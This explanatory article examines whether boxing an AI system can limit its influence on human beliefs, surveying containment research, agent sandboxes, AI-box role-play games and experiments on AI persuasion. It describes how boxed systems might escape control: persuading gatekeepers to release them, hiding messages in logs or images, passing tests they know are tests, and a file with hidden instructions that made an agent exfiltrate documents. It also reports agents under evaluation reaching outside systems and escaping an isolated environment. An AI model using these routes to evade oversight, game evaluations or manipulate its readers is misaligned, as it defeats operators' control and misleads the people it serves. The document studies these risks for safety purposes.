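# Whether Boxing an AI System Can Limit Its Influence on Human Beliefs

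## What boxing an AI means and which kinds of influence are in question

Boxing an AI system means running it where it can act on the outside world only through outputs that its operators choose to receive. The idea comes from AI safety research and is meant as a precaution for systems whose goals nobody can yet vouch for. Cutting off a program's access to networks, bank accounts and machinery prevents it from doing damage through them. People still read what the program writes, however, and it can influence their decisions. Whether boxing can limit that influence is a separate question from whether it can contain the program.

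The head and neck tumour board at a hospital in Mainz, Germany, is a regular meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists that recommends a treatment for each cancer patient. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the paperwork for 17 of these patients to two small language models running on a standard office notebook behind the hospital's firewall. The models controlled no equipment and had no access to the text of the treatment guidelines. Each model's only output was one written recommendation per patient. For one patient, the text from Google's gemma-3-12b mentioned a secondary finding on a CT scan that nobody had yet checked. The board had already made its decision, but it went back, amended the recommendation and added a follow-up examination.

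The same notebook also produced bad advice. Board members judged the text potentially hazardous, meaning that following it could harm the patient, in 27% of their ratings for gemma-3-12b and 17% for the other model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The board changed nothing in the other 16 cases. This may be partly due to a condition that the ethics committee placed on the board, not on the computer. The board had to reach its own decision before seeing the models' text, and could then revise it only where the text raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

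### Boxes, sandboxes, air gaps and oracles

A box is any arrangement that cuts an AI system off from the outside world except for chosen inputs and outputs. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, describe the task for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as broadly capable as a person. For them, containment means preventing the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keeping testers' observations of it trustworthy. An operator who types a question and reads the reply has authorised that reply, so containment in this sense can succeed completely even if the reply changes the operator's mind.

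A sandbox is the software form of a box. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes a tightly controlled environment for an untrusted application, which usually cannot reach the file system or the network. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that a web page could send to a visitor's browser. A present-day equivalent would be a coding model that can edit and run the files in one folder but cannot connect to anything else. A sandbox grants or refuses permission to use files, ports and memory, but it does not control how the text a program displays affects what people believe.

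An air gap is a physical separation. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that an air-gapped computer has no wired or wireless connection to other machines, so someone has to carry data across on a USB drive or similar device. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes one definition from a mailing-list discussion of network security rules that includes human intervention, so by that definition every air gap involves a person.

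Microsoft built an air-gapped system of this kind for US intelligence agencies, running a model based on GPT-4 on a cloud isolated from the internet. Fortune (2024), citing a company executive, reported that this was the first time a major language model had run fully separated from the internet. The agencies wanted help analysing a growing amount of classified material without the risk of leaks or hacking. The air gap separates that material from the internet but leaves analysts in contact with the model, since the system would be useless to them otherwise.

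*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), still the standard treatment of the idea, defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The Mainz notebook worked as one. "Oracle" describes what a system does, while "box" describes what surrounds it, so a system can be one without the other. A public chatbot with its tools switched off is an oracle on internet-connected servers, while a coding model free to act inside a sandbox is boxed but is not an oracle. Combining the two looks safest, since a boxed oracle has no tools to misuse and no network to misuse them on. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

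### Controlling the machine and controlling the answer

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's caution rests partly on a distinction between two kinds of precaution. Physical capability control covers measures such as housing the machine in a bunker and giving it no manipulators (arms or other devices for moving things). Epistemic capability control limits what the system knows and what it can say. An operator might withhold facts about the people who will read the answers, or accept only a yes or a no. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom point out that restricting a system's effects on the outside world does not cover the content of its answers, which operators still receive when the machine is in a bunker.

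A boxed oracle can still act through the person who reads its answers if it is persuasive. The reader then serves as its actuator, the part of a machine that turns a signal into movement. Oberman (2026) notes in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that this worry has accompanied the boxing tradition from the beginning. Oberman also sums up the case for relying on physical measures, which is that even a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it serves, cannot act against human interests if it cannot act at all. That premise is false when the reader can act on the system's answers.

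*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar reply to the more general objection that AI has no body. A robotic body is one channel of influence, and software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators are others. This shows that an AI without a body has ways to exert influence, but not how much influence it has. An oracle whose readers ignore its answers, for example, has no influence on them in practice. The size of the effect has to be measured, and it will differ between a tired clinician, a hostile examiner and a member of the public with a question about tax.

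Physical containment still removes the routes by which a system could affect the world without anyone reading anything, such as stealing a password, sending an unrequested email or copying a file. As operators close more of these routes, a larger share of the system's remaining effect has to pass through a human mind.

### Persuasion, manipulation and plain information

Most people would welcome some forms of influence through a human mind and resent others. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, defines the usual terms from broad to narrow. Influence is any change brought about in someone's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making in a way that the person can in principle resist, which separates it from coercion. It includes rational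 persuasion, which uses open argument and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that works by producing false beliefs.

Persuasion is changing someone's belief or decision through communication, whether the reasons given are good or bad. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. A salesman who lists a car's real merits and faults is persuading without manipulating. If he invents a rival buyer, he is manipulating the customer through deception. He can also manipulate without saying anything false, by keeping the customer in the showroom until they are exhausted.

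Researchers disagree over whether the definitions should require intent. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing a person's capacity to reason. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion without requiring intent, as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. Their example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Google did not intend to convince him of that, and it is hard to say whether "intent" applies to the chatbot.

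The broader definition is more useful for boxing. A box has to handle all of a system's output, and a false belief does the same damage whether the system meant to deceive or made a statistical error. Intent matters more for predicting how a system will behave under a new restriction, since a system that chooses its words for their effect may find a way around a rule that would be enough to contain errors.

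The line between manipulation and honest argument is also blurry in practice. Jones and Bergen doubt that a bright line exists in many cases, and give the example of selecting facts so that every statement is true but the overall impression is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as leaving people with beliefs they authentically endorse, but it also acknowledges that harmful manipulation is difficult to tell from legitimate influence. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on filtering out manipulative text. A filter can, at least in principle, check sentences for falsehood, but it is much harder to detect when a true sentence has taken the place of a more important one.

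Even a perfect filter would leave much influence in place, because true and welcome information also changes decisions. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain and asked them four multiple-choice questions about the case. The physicians then saw advice from GPT-4 and could revise their answers. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those whose patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% among those whose patient was a Black woman. The study used a single scripted case and had no comparison group that reconsidered without the advice, so the size of the gain may differ in other settings. Still, the physicians changed their minds after reading a machine's text, mostly for the better, and a definition of influence that covered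 only trickery would exclude this effect.

An AI system's helpful and harmful influence reach people through the same channel. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated an AI assistant inside the patient-record software of 16 Kenyan clinics and found both kinds of influence in similar numbers. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 encounters, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that the final version had fully dealt with. The software was not strictly boxed, but anything that simply made clinicians take less from it would have reduced both the number of harmful recommendations they adopted and the number of risks they resolved.

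*Epistemic influence* means any change, good or bad, that a system's outputs cause in what people believe and, through those beliefs, in what they decide.

### The path from the system to the world

All of these cases follow one causal chain:

**system → output → reader's belief → reader's action → world**

In Mainz, the output was a page of text, the belief was that a finding on a scan still needed attention, and the action was an amended recommendation. Besides answers to questions, output includes logs, test scores and error messages, because these also carry information from the system to people, whether or not the box's designers thought of them as output channels.

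Oberman models the later links with a probability, ε. At each step, the person does what the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. When ε is 1, the system acts through the person as directly as if it were acting itself. When ε is 0, the system has no influence, and Oberman calls it a boxed oracle. Setting ε to 0 is a much stronger condition than a sandbox or an air gap can supply, because ε depends on the reader, on what the reader has come to expect of the system, and on what happens to a message after it appears on the screen and before the reader decides.

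The formula leaves out one common kind of response, as Oberman acknowledges. Suppose a navigation app recommends a left turn, and the driver infers that there must be traffic ahead and takes a third road. The driver neither followed the advice nor ignored it, but it still caused the detour. So counting how often people follow advice misses some of its influence.

Discussions of boxing often conflate two different outcomes of an AI system's influence. The system may persuade a gatekeeper, a person who talks to it and can release it, to let it out. Or it may change readers' beliefs and decisions while it remains boxed.

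Release is a single act at an identifiable moment, so operators can guard against it directly, for example by requiring several people to agree or by ensuring that nobody who talks to the system can release it. Once released, the system is no longer physically contained and can affect the world without anyone reading its output. A system that stays in the box can still influence people as they keep using its answers, with no single moment to guard against, and an inspection of the box would find nothing wrong. A gatekeeper could refuse every request for release over many years while basing budgets, treatments or research plans on what the system wrote.

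Evidence about whether an AI can persuade a gatekeeper to release it is therefore weak evidence about whether it can change people's beliefs, and vice versa. A gatekeeper's refusal reveals little about how much their other opinions have changed, because refusing is the one thing they prepared to do. Likewise, an experiment in which a chatbot shifts people's views on a public policy does not show that the same people would release an AI they had been told to keep boxed.

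The question is therefore which links in the chain of influence a box can cut, and how much usefulness is lost by cutting them. Physical containment blocks influence that bypasses the reader. Influence through the reader begins with the output, and operators can easily block it by never looking at the result, if they don't mind giving up its usefulness. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". The practical options lie between ignoring the output and allowing unrestricted conversation. Operators might shorten the answers, narrow what the system knows, or make readers check a claim before they act on it, but each of these restrictions gives up some usefulness. Had the Mainz board never read the notebook's text, the hazardous advice could not have affected anyone, but the finding on the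 CT scan might have gone unchecked.

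## What a sandbox blocks and what still reaches people

An operator can put several barriers around a program written by an untrusted model. The operating system already provides process isolation, which gives each running program its own memory and stops it from accessing other programs' memory. A sandbox adds limits on files and network connections. Linux's seccomp, for instance, lets a program start and then disables most of the requests it could make to the operating system. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system, so a program that seizes control of the inner system still has to break into the outer one. The operator can also disconnect the real machine from all networks, which is called an air gap, and restore it to a known clean state after the run. This secure reset has to cover firmware, the low-level software stored in a machine's components, because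 a program hidden there would survive wiping the disk.

None of these barriers is reliable alone. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had critical flaws disclosed within the previous two years. Air gaps can fail when developers make a forbidden connection to get round a technical problem. A computation can also make a machine's circuits emit radio signals that someone outside could pick up. The usual remedy is to combine different kinds of barriers, so that one flaw does not let the system escape, and to add alarms so that developers can shut the system down if it breaks through a layer.

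### Six requirements for a container

*The AGI Containment Problem* illustrates the task with an AI trained to get the highest possible score at Super Mario. Human players have already found bugs that let them run code of their own from inside the game and so reach the largest score its memory can hold. An AI that found the same bugs might go on to break out of the game console's software and into the server underneath, if that allowed a still larger number. It would need no goal beyond the score. A container fit for such a system has to meet six requirements:

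- It blocks every input and output that the developers did not intend, including radio interference, deleted files still on the disk and data left over from an earlier test.
- It keeps log files and debugging information out of the system's control, so that they record the computation that actually took place.
- It supports dependable automatic checks, including tripwires that shut the system down, and the system can neither remove these nor study them in detail.
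- It makes every run repeatable from the same inputs, so that developers can reproduce odd behaviour.
- It allows a secure reset after each test.
- It prevents experiments on the same hardware from signalling to each other.

An air gap helps mainly with the first of the six requirements, and in 2016 no available software met them all. None of the requirements covers how an accurate record affects the person reading it, which is a reasonable omission for a testing tool. Babcock and colleagues regard containment as a way to study systems until developers can build ones that don't need containing, not as a long-term solution.

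Containment measures can be grouped by how much they burden developers. Light containment, such as firewalls, virtual machines and ordinary sandboxes, takes about as much trouble as adopting a software library. Medium containment is a noticeable burden, such as stopping the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, or adding an outside supervisor that watches in real time. Heavy containment makes the system much less useful. Developers might put the data centre somewhere very inaccessible, run the whole computation in encrypted form, or accept only answers to a few yes-or-no questions, shuffled before anyone sees them.

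Babcock and colleagues expected that developers who think they are far from human-level AI would accept only light measures, and that competition would rule out heavy ones. Only one of these examples, the yes-or-no limit, directly restricts what the system can tell people, and it is a heavy measure.

### Agent sandboxes in 2026

Most of today's agent sandboxes would count as light containment, and they enclose less of the system than the 2016 design did. An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the model's requests, such as reading a file or running a command, and feeds back the results. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released software for containing agents. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the model runs outside the sandbox and only its commands run inside. Evaluators decide separately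 which tools the model can use, how strongly to isolate the sandbox from the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. They can use lightweight containers to get started and full virtual machines for high-risk tests.

Commercial products are isolated in similar ways. *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the AI company Anthropic isolates its model Claude. In an ordinary chat, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear after the session. Claude Code, which works on a programmer's own computer, has a sandbox that lets it read files but write only inside the working folder, with the network off by default. Claude Cowork, meant for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that can access little of the host computer beyond the folder the user has selected. OpenAI also keeps the network off by default in its coding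 agent, Codex. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Open-source agents are often less well protected. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four popular ones, in which several protections failed even against attackers with modest capabilities. All four mixed trusted and untrusted material in the text they gave the model. Pirch and colleagues think established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, though not all.

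Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any failure during start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent out and kept only code execution inside, which let Claude keep talking to the user and help find the fault even when the virtual machine had crashed. Anthropic judged that the change had minimal impact on security, which is plausible, since the virtual machine still controls what the code can do with files and networks. But Claude now talks to the user from outside the virtual machine.

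Users can also approve actions that a sandbox would otherwise block. Claude Code originally asked permission before every write, command or network connection, and users approved roughly 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw, though many of the approvals may have been correct, since most of what a coding agent does is harmless. Adding a sandbox cut the requests by 84%. Each remaining request is an output that a person reads before deciding whether to let the agent do more.

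In 2026, developers and AISI disclosed that agents under test had acted on outside computer systems or real people. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describe cases where the agents had internet access, by mistake in Anthropic's tests and on purpose in AISI's. These cases therefore do not show a sealed box failing, but OpenAI's models did break out of an isolated environment.

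### The channels that stay open

Even a container that works perfectly has outputs, because its operators want them. The main ones are these:

| Channel | Who reads it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The user, and anyone the user passes them to | Beliefs about the subject of the question |
| Code | Programmers who review it | What software they run outside the sandbox |
| Images | Users and testers | Beliefs about what the picture shows |
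| Permission requests | The user | What the agent can reach |
| Logs and transcripts | Developers, security staff and evaluators | Beliefs about how the system behaves |
| Test scores | Developers, managers and regulators | Whether to release the system |

Code is a special case because it can run again after someone has read it. The sandbox limits what a program does while it runs inside the sandbox. Once a programmer accepts the program and installs it elsewhere, it runs with whatever permissions the new machine gives it.

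Readers of logs usually see only part of them. Pirch and colleagues note that an agent's full transcript includes tool calls, their results and intermediate reasoning, and that the user's settings partly determine how much of this appears on screen. Evaluators, by contrast, have too much material. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading to review 122. When software selects the passages that people read, its selection also affects how the system's output influences their beliefs.

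Operators need these records. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats capturing evidence as part of what makes something an AI sandbox, since reviewers need it to decide what they can safely conclude about a system. Stronger isolation can even make people more dependent on the sandbox's own records. Companies using Cowork complained that their security software could not see inside its virtual machine. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

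*The AGI Containment Problem* recommends restricting these channels further as systems become more capable. Past some level of intelligence, it advises against two-way conversations with an untrusted system, partly because people playing the AI in role-playing games have talked gatekeepers into releasing them. At a still higher level, it advises developers to treat "even log files and metrics" with great care.

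A system may be able to influence people through a log it cannot tamper with, because the log records its computations and it may be able to choose them for what the log will show. Babcock and colleagues suggest that a system could shape a graph of its own power use, or hide a message in an image, to reach someone who does not realise that plugging in a cable matters. They add that alarms may have to omit details of what set them off, which would leave operators knowing less about the events they most need to understand.

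They offer no experiment on logs, and a power graph is a poor medium for making an argument. Test scores pose a more ordinary risk, with no hidden message. *The AGI Containment Problem* predicts that a system that knows it is being tested will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property the test is meant to measure. A falsely high safety score contains very little information, but a company could still believe it and release the system.

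### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists had begun to study unwanted channels decades earlier. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered how a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data can stop it from passing the data back to the program's supplier. The customer might be a company using an outside firm's tax software on its accounts.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel, including storage channels and legitimate channels. Storage channels are places, such as temporary files, where the program can write something for its owner to read later. Legitimate channels are outputs the owner has a right to see, such as the bill for using the program. The program could encode confidential data in the amount it charges. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce this leak to between a few bits and tens of bits (a bit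 is the information in one choice between two equally likely options), but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

Covert channels carry information through effects that nobody designed for communication. For example, a program might alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, and another program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in speed. Lampson pointed out that with suitable coding, any such effect, however faint, can carry a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

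Forbidding the program to call any other program would solve the problem, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed masking instead, in which the customer determines everything the program sends through its legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer can work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system can slow the program to a pace the customer has specified. A customer willing to accept some leakage can save money by limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead.

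Lampson's aim was to stop a program from sending information to anyone except its caller. An AI box has to protect the caller, who is the operator reading the AI's answers. Masking does not help the operator, because it would require working out the AI's answer in advance, as a customer can do with a bill. An operator who could do that would have no reason to ask the question.

Lampson also set aside the possibility that the program does its job badly. He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, but noted that incorrect outputs at least give the customer evidence for a complaint. Bad advice from an AI is harder to deal with because the reader may act on it without finding out that it was wrong.

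### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) later introduced noninterference, the property that nothing at all gets through. SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, explains it using security domains, which are parts of a system with different access rights. One domain is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence the outputs the other later sees.

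For a boxed AI, let S be what the system computes and O everything the reader observes. With probabilities, noninterference requires that

P(O = o | S = s) = P(O = o) for every o and s.

In words, the chance of seeing any particular thing is the same whatever the system has computed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives

P(S = s | O = o) = P(O = o | S = s) × P(S = s) / P(O = o) = P(S = s).

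The reader learns nothing about the system's computation by looking at the screen. The same is true of any fact W about the world if information about W could have reached the screen only through the system. O is then independent of W too, so P(W | O) = P(W).

Suppose a chemist thinks there is a 50% chance that a new compound is toxic. A boxed system, which is right 90% of the time whether or not the compound is toxic, turns on a red lamp for "toxic" and a green one for "safe". If the red lamp turns on, the chemist should raise that estimate to 90%. If someone has cut the wire so that the red lamp is always on, the estimate should stay at 50%.

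A chemist who doesn't know the wire was cut will still move to 90%. The lamp has changed the chemist's belief, but the system doesn't control the change, because the lamp would have been red whatever the system computed. Noninterference therefore removes the system's ability to steer its readers, though they can still be mistaken about what they are looking at.

Noninterference has been most useful where some people should see a program's results and others should not. SRI credits it with providing a formal basis for military security policies with several levels of secrecy. Such a policy can ensure that secret work doesn't affect what people without clearance see, but analysts with clearance still read that work. Like those analysts, the people who use a boxed AI still read its output.

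### A simulated world that nobody watches

In 2010, David Chalmers remarked that a leakproof system would be impossible or pointless. He was discussing a box that was an entire simulated world. Developers would create an AI inside it and design the world's laws so that no action there could affect anything outside. They could then watch how the AI behaved, perhaps over many generations of improved systems, before deciding whether to give it access to the real world.

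Chalmers objects that observing the simulated world already leaks information from it, and that this information affects the observer. In the notation above, observation makes O depend on S. A simulation that nobody could observe would be leakproof, but the developers built it to find out whether the AI inside was benign, and they couldn't do that without observing it.

Chalmers argued that an AI with access to human writing could model its observers and choose its behavior to affect them, even without a conversation. He therefore also wanted to keep information about people from leaking into the simulated world, including hints that someone had designed it. He thought that even this would almost certainly fail to confine a superintelligence. He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems, because he thought they were almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

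The argument establishes that an observed system has some effect on its observers. The size of that effect and the system's control over it depend on what the observers see and what they do next.

### Where data goes and what it means

An outside researcher reported a fault in Claude Cowork in which hidden instructions in a file led Claude to send a user's documents to an outsider's account on Anthropic's own service. The sandbox's network filter let the documents through because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. As Anthropic put it, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company fixed the fault by adding a second filter, which checks that each request carries the session's own credentials.

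Both filters check things that a computer can identify without understanding the documents, an address and a credential. Limits on memory, files and processing time work the same way, but the effect on a reader depends on what the data means to that person. A message recommending 5 milligrams of a drug and one recommending 50 are almost the same size and reach the same screen by the same route. The sandbox can block both or let both through, but its checks can't identify which one is dangerous.

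## How far an AI can change minds by conversation

A sandbox lets text through regardless of its meaning, so the harm a message can do depends on how much words alone can influence the reader. In the best-known test of this, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, offered in 2002 to play a boxed AI and try to persuade a guard to release him. He was responding to people who kept telling him that a sealed computer with a single text channel would be safe because its guards could always refuse to release the AI.

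### The AI-box games

One person plays the boxed AI, another plays its gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The rules Yudkowsky wrote after his first two games let the AI player lie and use any argument, but not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can resist by any means, including being illogical or dropping out of character. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to let it out. Afterwards the players reveal only the result, unless both agree to reveal more.

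Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, promising Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box. Both released him. After people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two.

Later AI players have mostly lost. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage described getting past a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, and a third person who read the logs confirmed that both had followed the rules. The other win in the title came when Tuxedage was the gatekeeper. He thought that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception was an anomaly. His next two opponents paid $300 each to play him, and both held out, according to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. One of them had put his chance of winning below 1%. After five hours and 17,000 words,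 this gatekeeper thought there was a large chance that Tuxedage would have won if he had not described his general methods in earlier posts.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game that Datawitch was equally certain of winning against a housemate called Ra. No money was at stake. After about four hours, Datawitch typed the words that released Ra, and afterwards could still hardly believe it.

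These games disprove the narrow claim that a person who has resolved in advance to say no cannot be talked into saying yes. A few people who had resolved to say no let the AI player out, even though a human was playing the AI.

The AI-box games can't establish how often an AI would persuade a gatekeeper to release it. There have been few games, and the players chose to take part, often because the puzzle fascinated them. In the comments under Datawitch's post, someone who had won as gatekeeper wondered whether people don't bother to report such wins. Another commenter pointed out that, without transcripts, outsiders can't rule out a private bribe or a gatekeeper who conceded to draw attention to AI safety. There is no evidence that either happened. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that sceptics couldn't read the winning argument and decide that it would never have worked on them. He calls the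 results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The games differ from a real laboratory in ways that could make them understate or overstate an AI's chance of persuading its gatekeeper. A real gatekeeper might face a far more capable system every working day for years. But a gatekeeper in the game knows that giving in releases nothing dangerous. The rules also give one person sole power over the release and forbid discussing the decision with friends, and a laboratory could easily avoid both. One of Datawitch's readers compared the game to a prison, where inmates talk to guards all day and very rarely talk their way out. Others questioned how rare escapes are, but none of the escapes they listed involved an inmate persuading a guard.

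The scoring is a bigger limitation for studying beliefs, because the AI wins only if it is released. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an AI player describes losing to a gatekeeper who used bureaucratic delays, such as repeatedly checking with colleagues or announcing that a test was illegal. The gatekeeper won under Yudkowsky's rules even though, within the story, the gatekeeper had given the AI the medical databases of 500 hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and had released nanobots the AI had designed into the atmosphere.

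### Political persuasion in paid studies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers had instructed each model to argue one side of one of 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. To measure how far the conversations moved people's beliefs, the researchers used a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation.

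The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, or by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers varied several things that might make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra movement, in points |
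|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which draft reply would change the listener's mind most. When they used it to choose replies for Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, Llama moved people about 9 points instead of about 6, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A boxed system may therefore be persuasive even if it is small.

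The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. They were more persuasive when told to use facts than when told to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Giving the models information about the participant helped much less than many people had feared. However, they received at most the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine personal details, so a system that has worked with someone for years might be more persuasive.

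More information also meant more errors. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web access to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a model combining everything that worked best would move people 15.9 points on average, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

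The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the total number of claims affected persuasion, but the number of false ones made no clear additional difference. A filter that removed only falsehoods might therefore not have made these conversations much less persuasive.

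Other studies have also found large effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145 and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a trial in which AI was more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

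Most of this research tested models that had been told to persuade. The operators of a boxed system would instead ask it for an analysis or a design, and its reply would push them towards a particular conclusion only if the system had an aim of its own or had made a mistake. The experiments therefore measure how much a model can change people's minds when it tries, but not how often a boxed system would try.

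### From opinions to signatures

Moving a slider on a survey takes almost no effort, and an opinion that never leads to action has little effect on the world. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) looks at what people do after a conversation. The study recruited 14,779 UK adults and had models try to persuade them to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The models were instructed not to reveal this aim. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the campaign and pressed the button.

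In the first experiment, in September 2025, people who had talked with a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had chatted about a non-political topic such as recycling. In the second, in March 2026, the difference was 19.7 points. The two experiments used partly different models, petitions and persuasion strategies, so the rise isn't evidence that AI became more persuasive. Participants who had talked with a persuasive model also gave slightly more money to the organisations behind the petitions.

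The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. As in the earlier experiments, telling a model to argue from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of the second experiment's eight strategies at getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the model mix all the others. These comparisons covered only 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second, so they could have missed a modest link between changing opinions and getting signatures.

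The two effects also occurred largely in different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from supporters, whom the models had persuaded to act on a view they already held.

This result complicates the chain from output to belief to action. A supporter who signs a petition may have changed no opinion about nuclear weapons, only a smaller belief, perhaps that signing is worth two minutes. An operator who asked staff whether their views had changed could miss this influence entirely. The result also suggests that a gatekeeper who already half wants to release a system is more at risk of being persuaded than one who is firmly against it, although signing a petition is a much smaller step than releasing an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that they measured only actions that took little effort, and that they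 had paid participants for their attention.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to discuss a subject that a researcher had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a service resembling popular commercial chatbots, with web search, voice and a phone version, and ran it on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it, and gave them four weeks to get used to it.

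In August 2026 they divided 3,160 of these people at random into three groups. For the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the chatbot without the instruction, and then had one conversation during the final survey in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI.

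Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then add a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation. If no opening came, it was not to raise the subject. Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give the covert approach a good chance of working, because few Americans have firm views on it and everyday questions about work and money offer many ways to bring it up. They also paid participants $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations.

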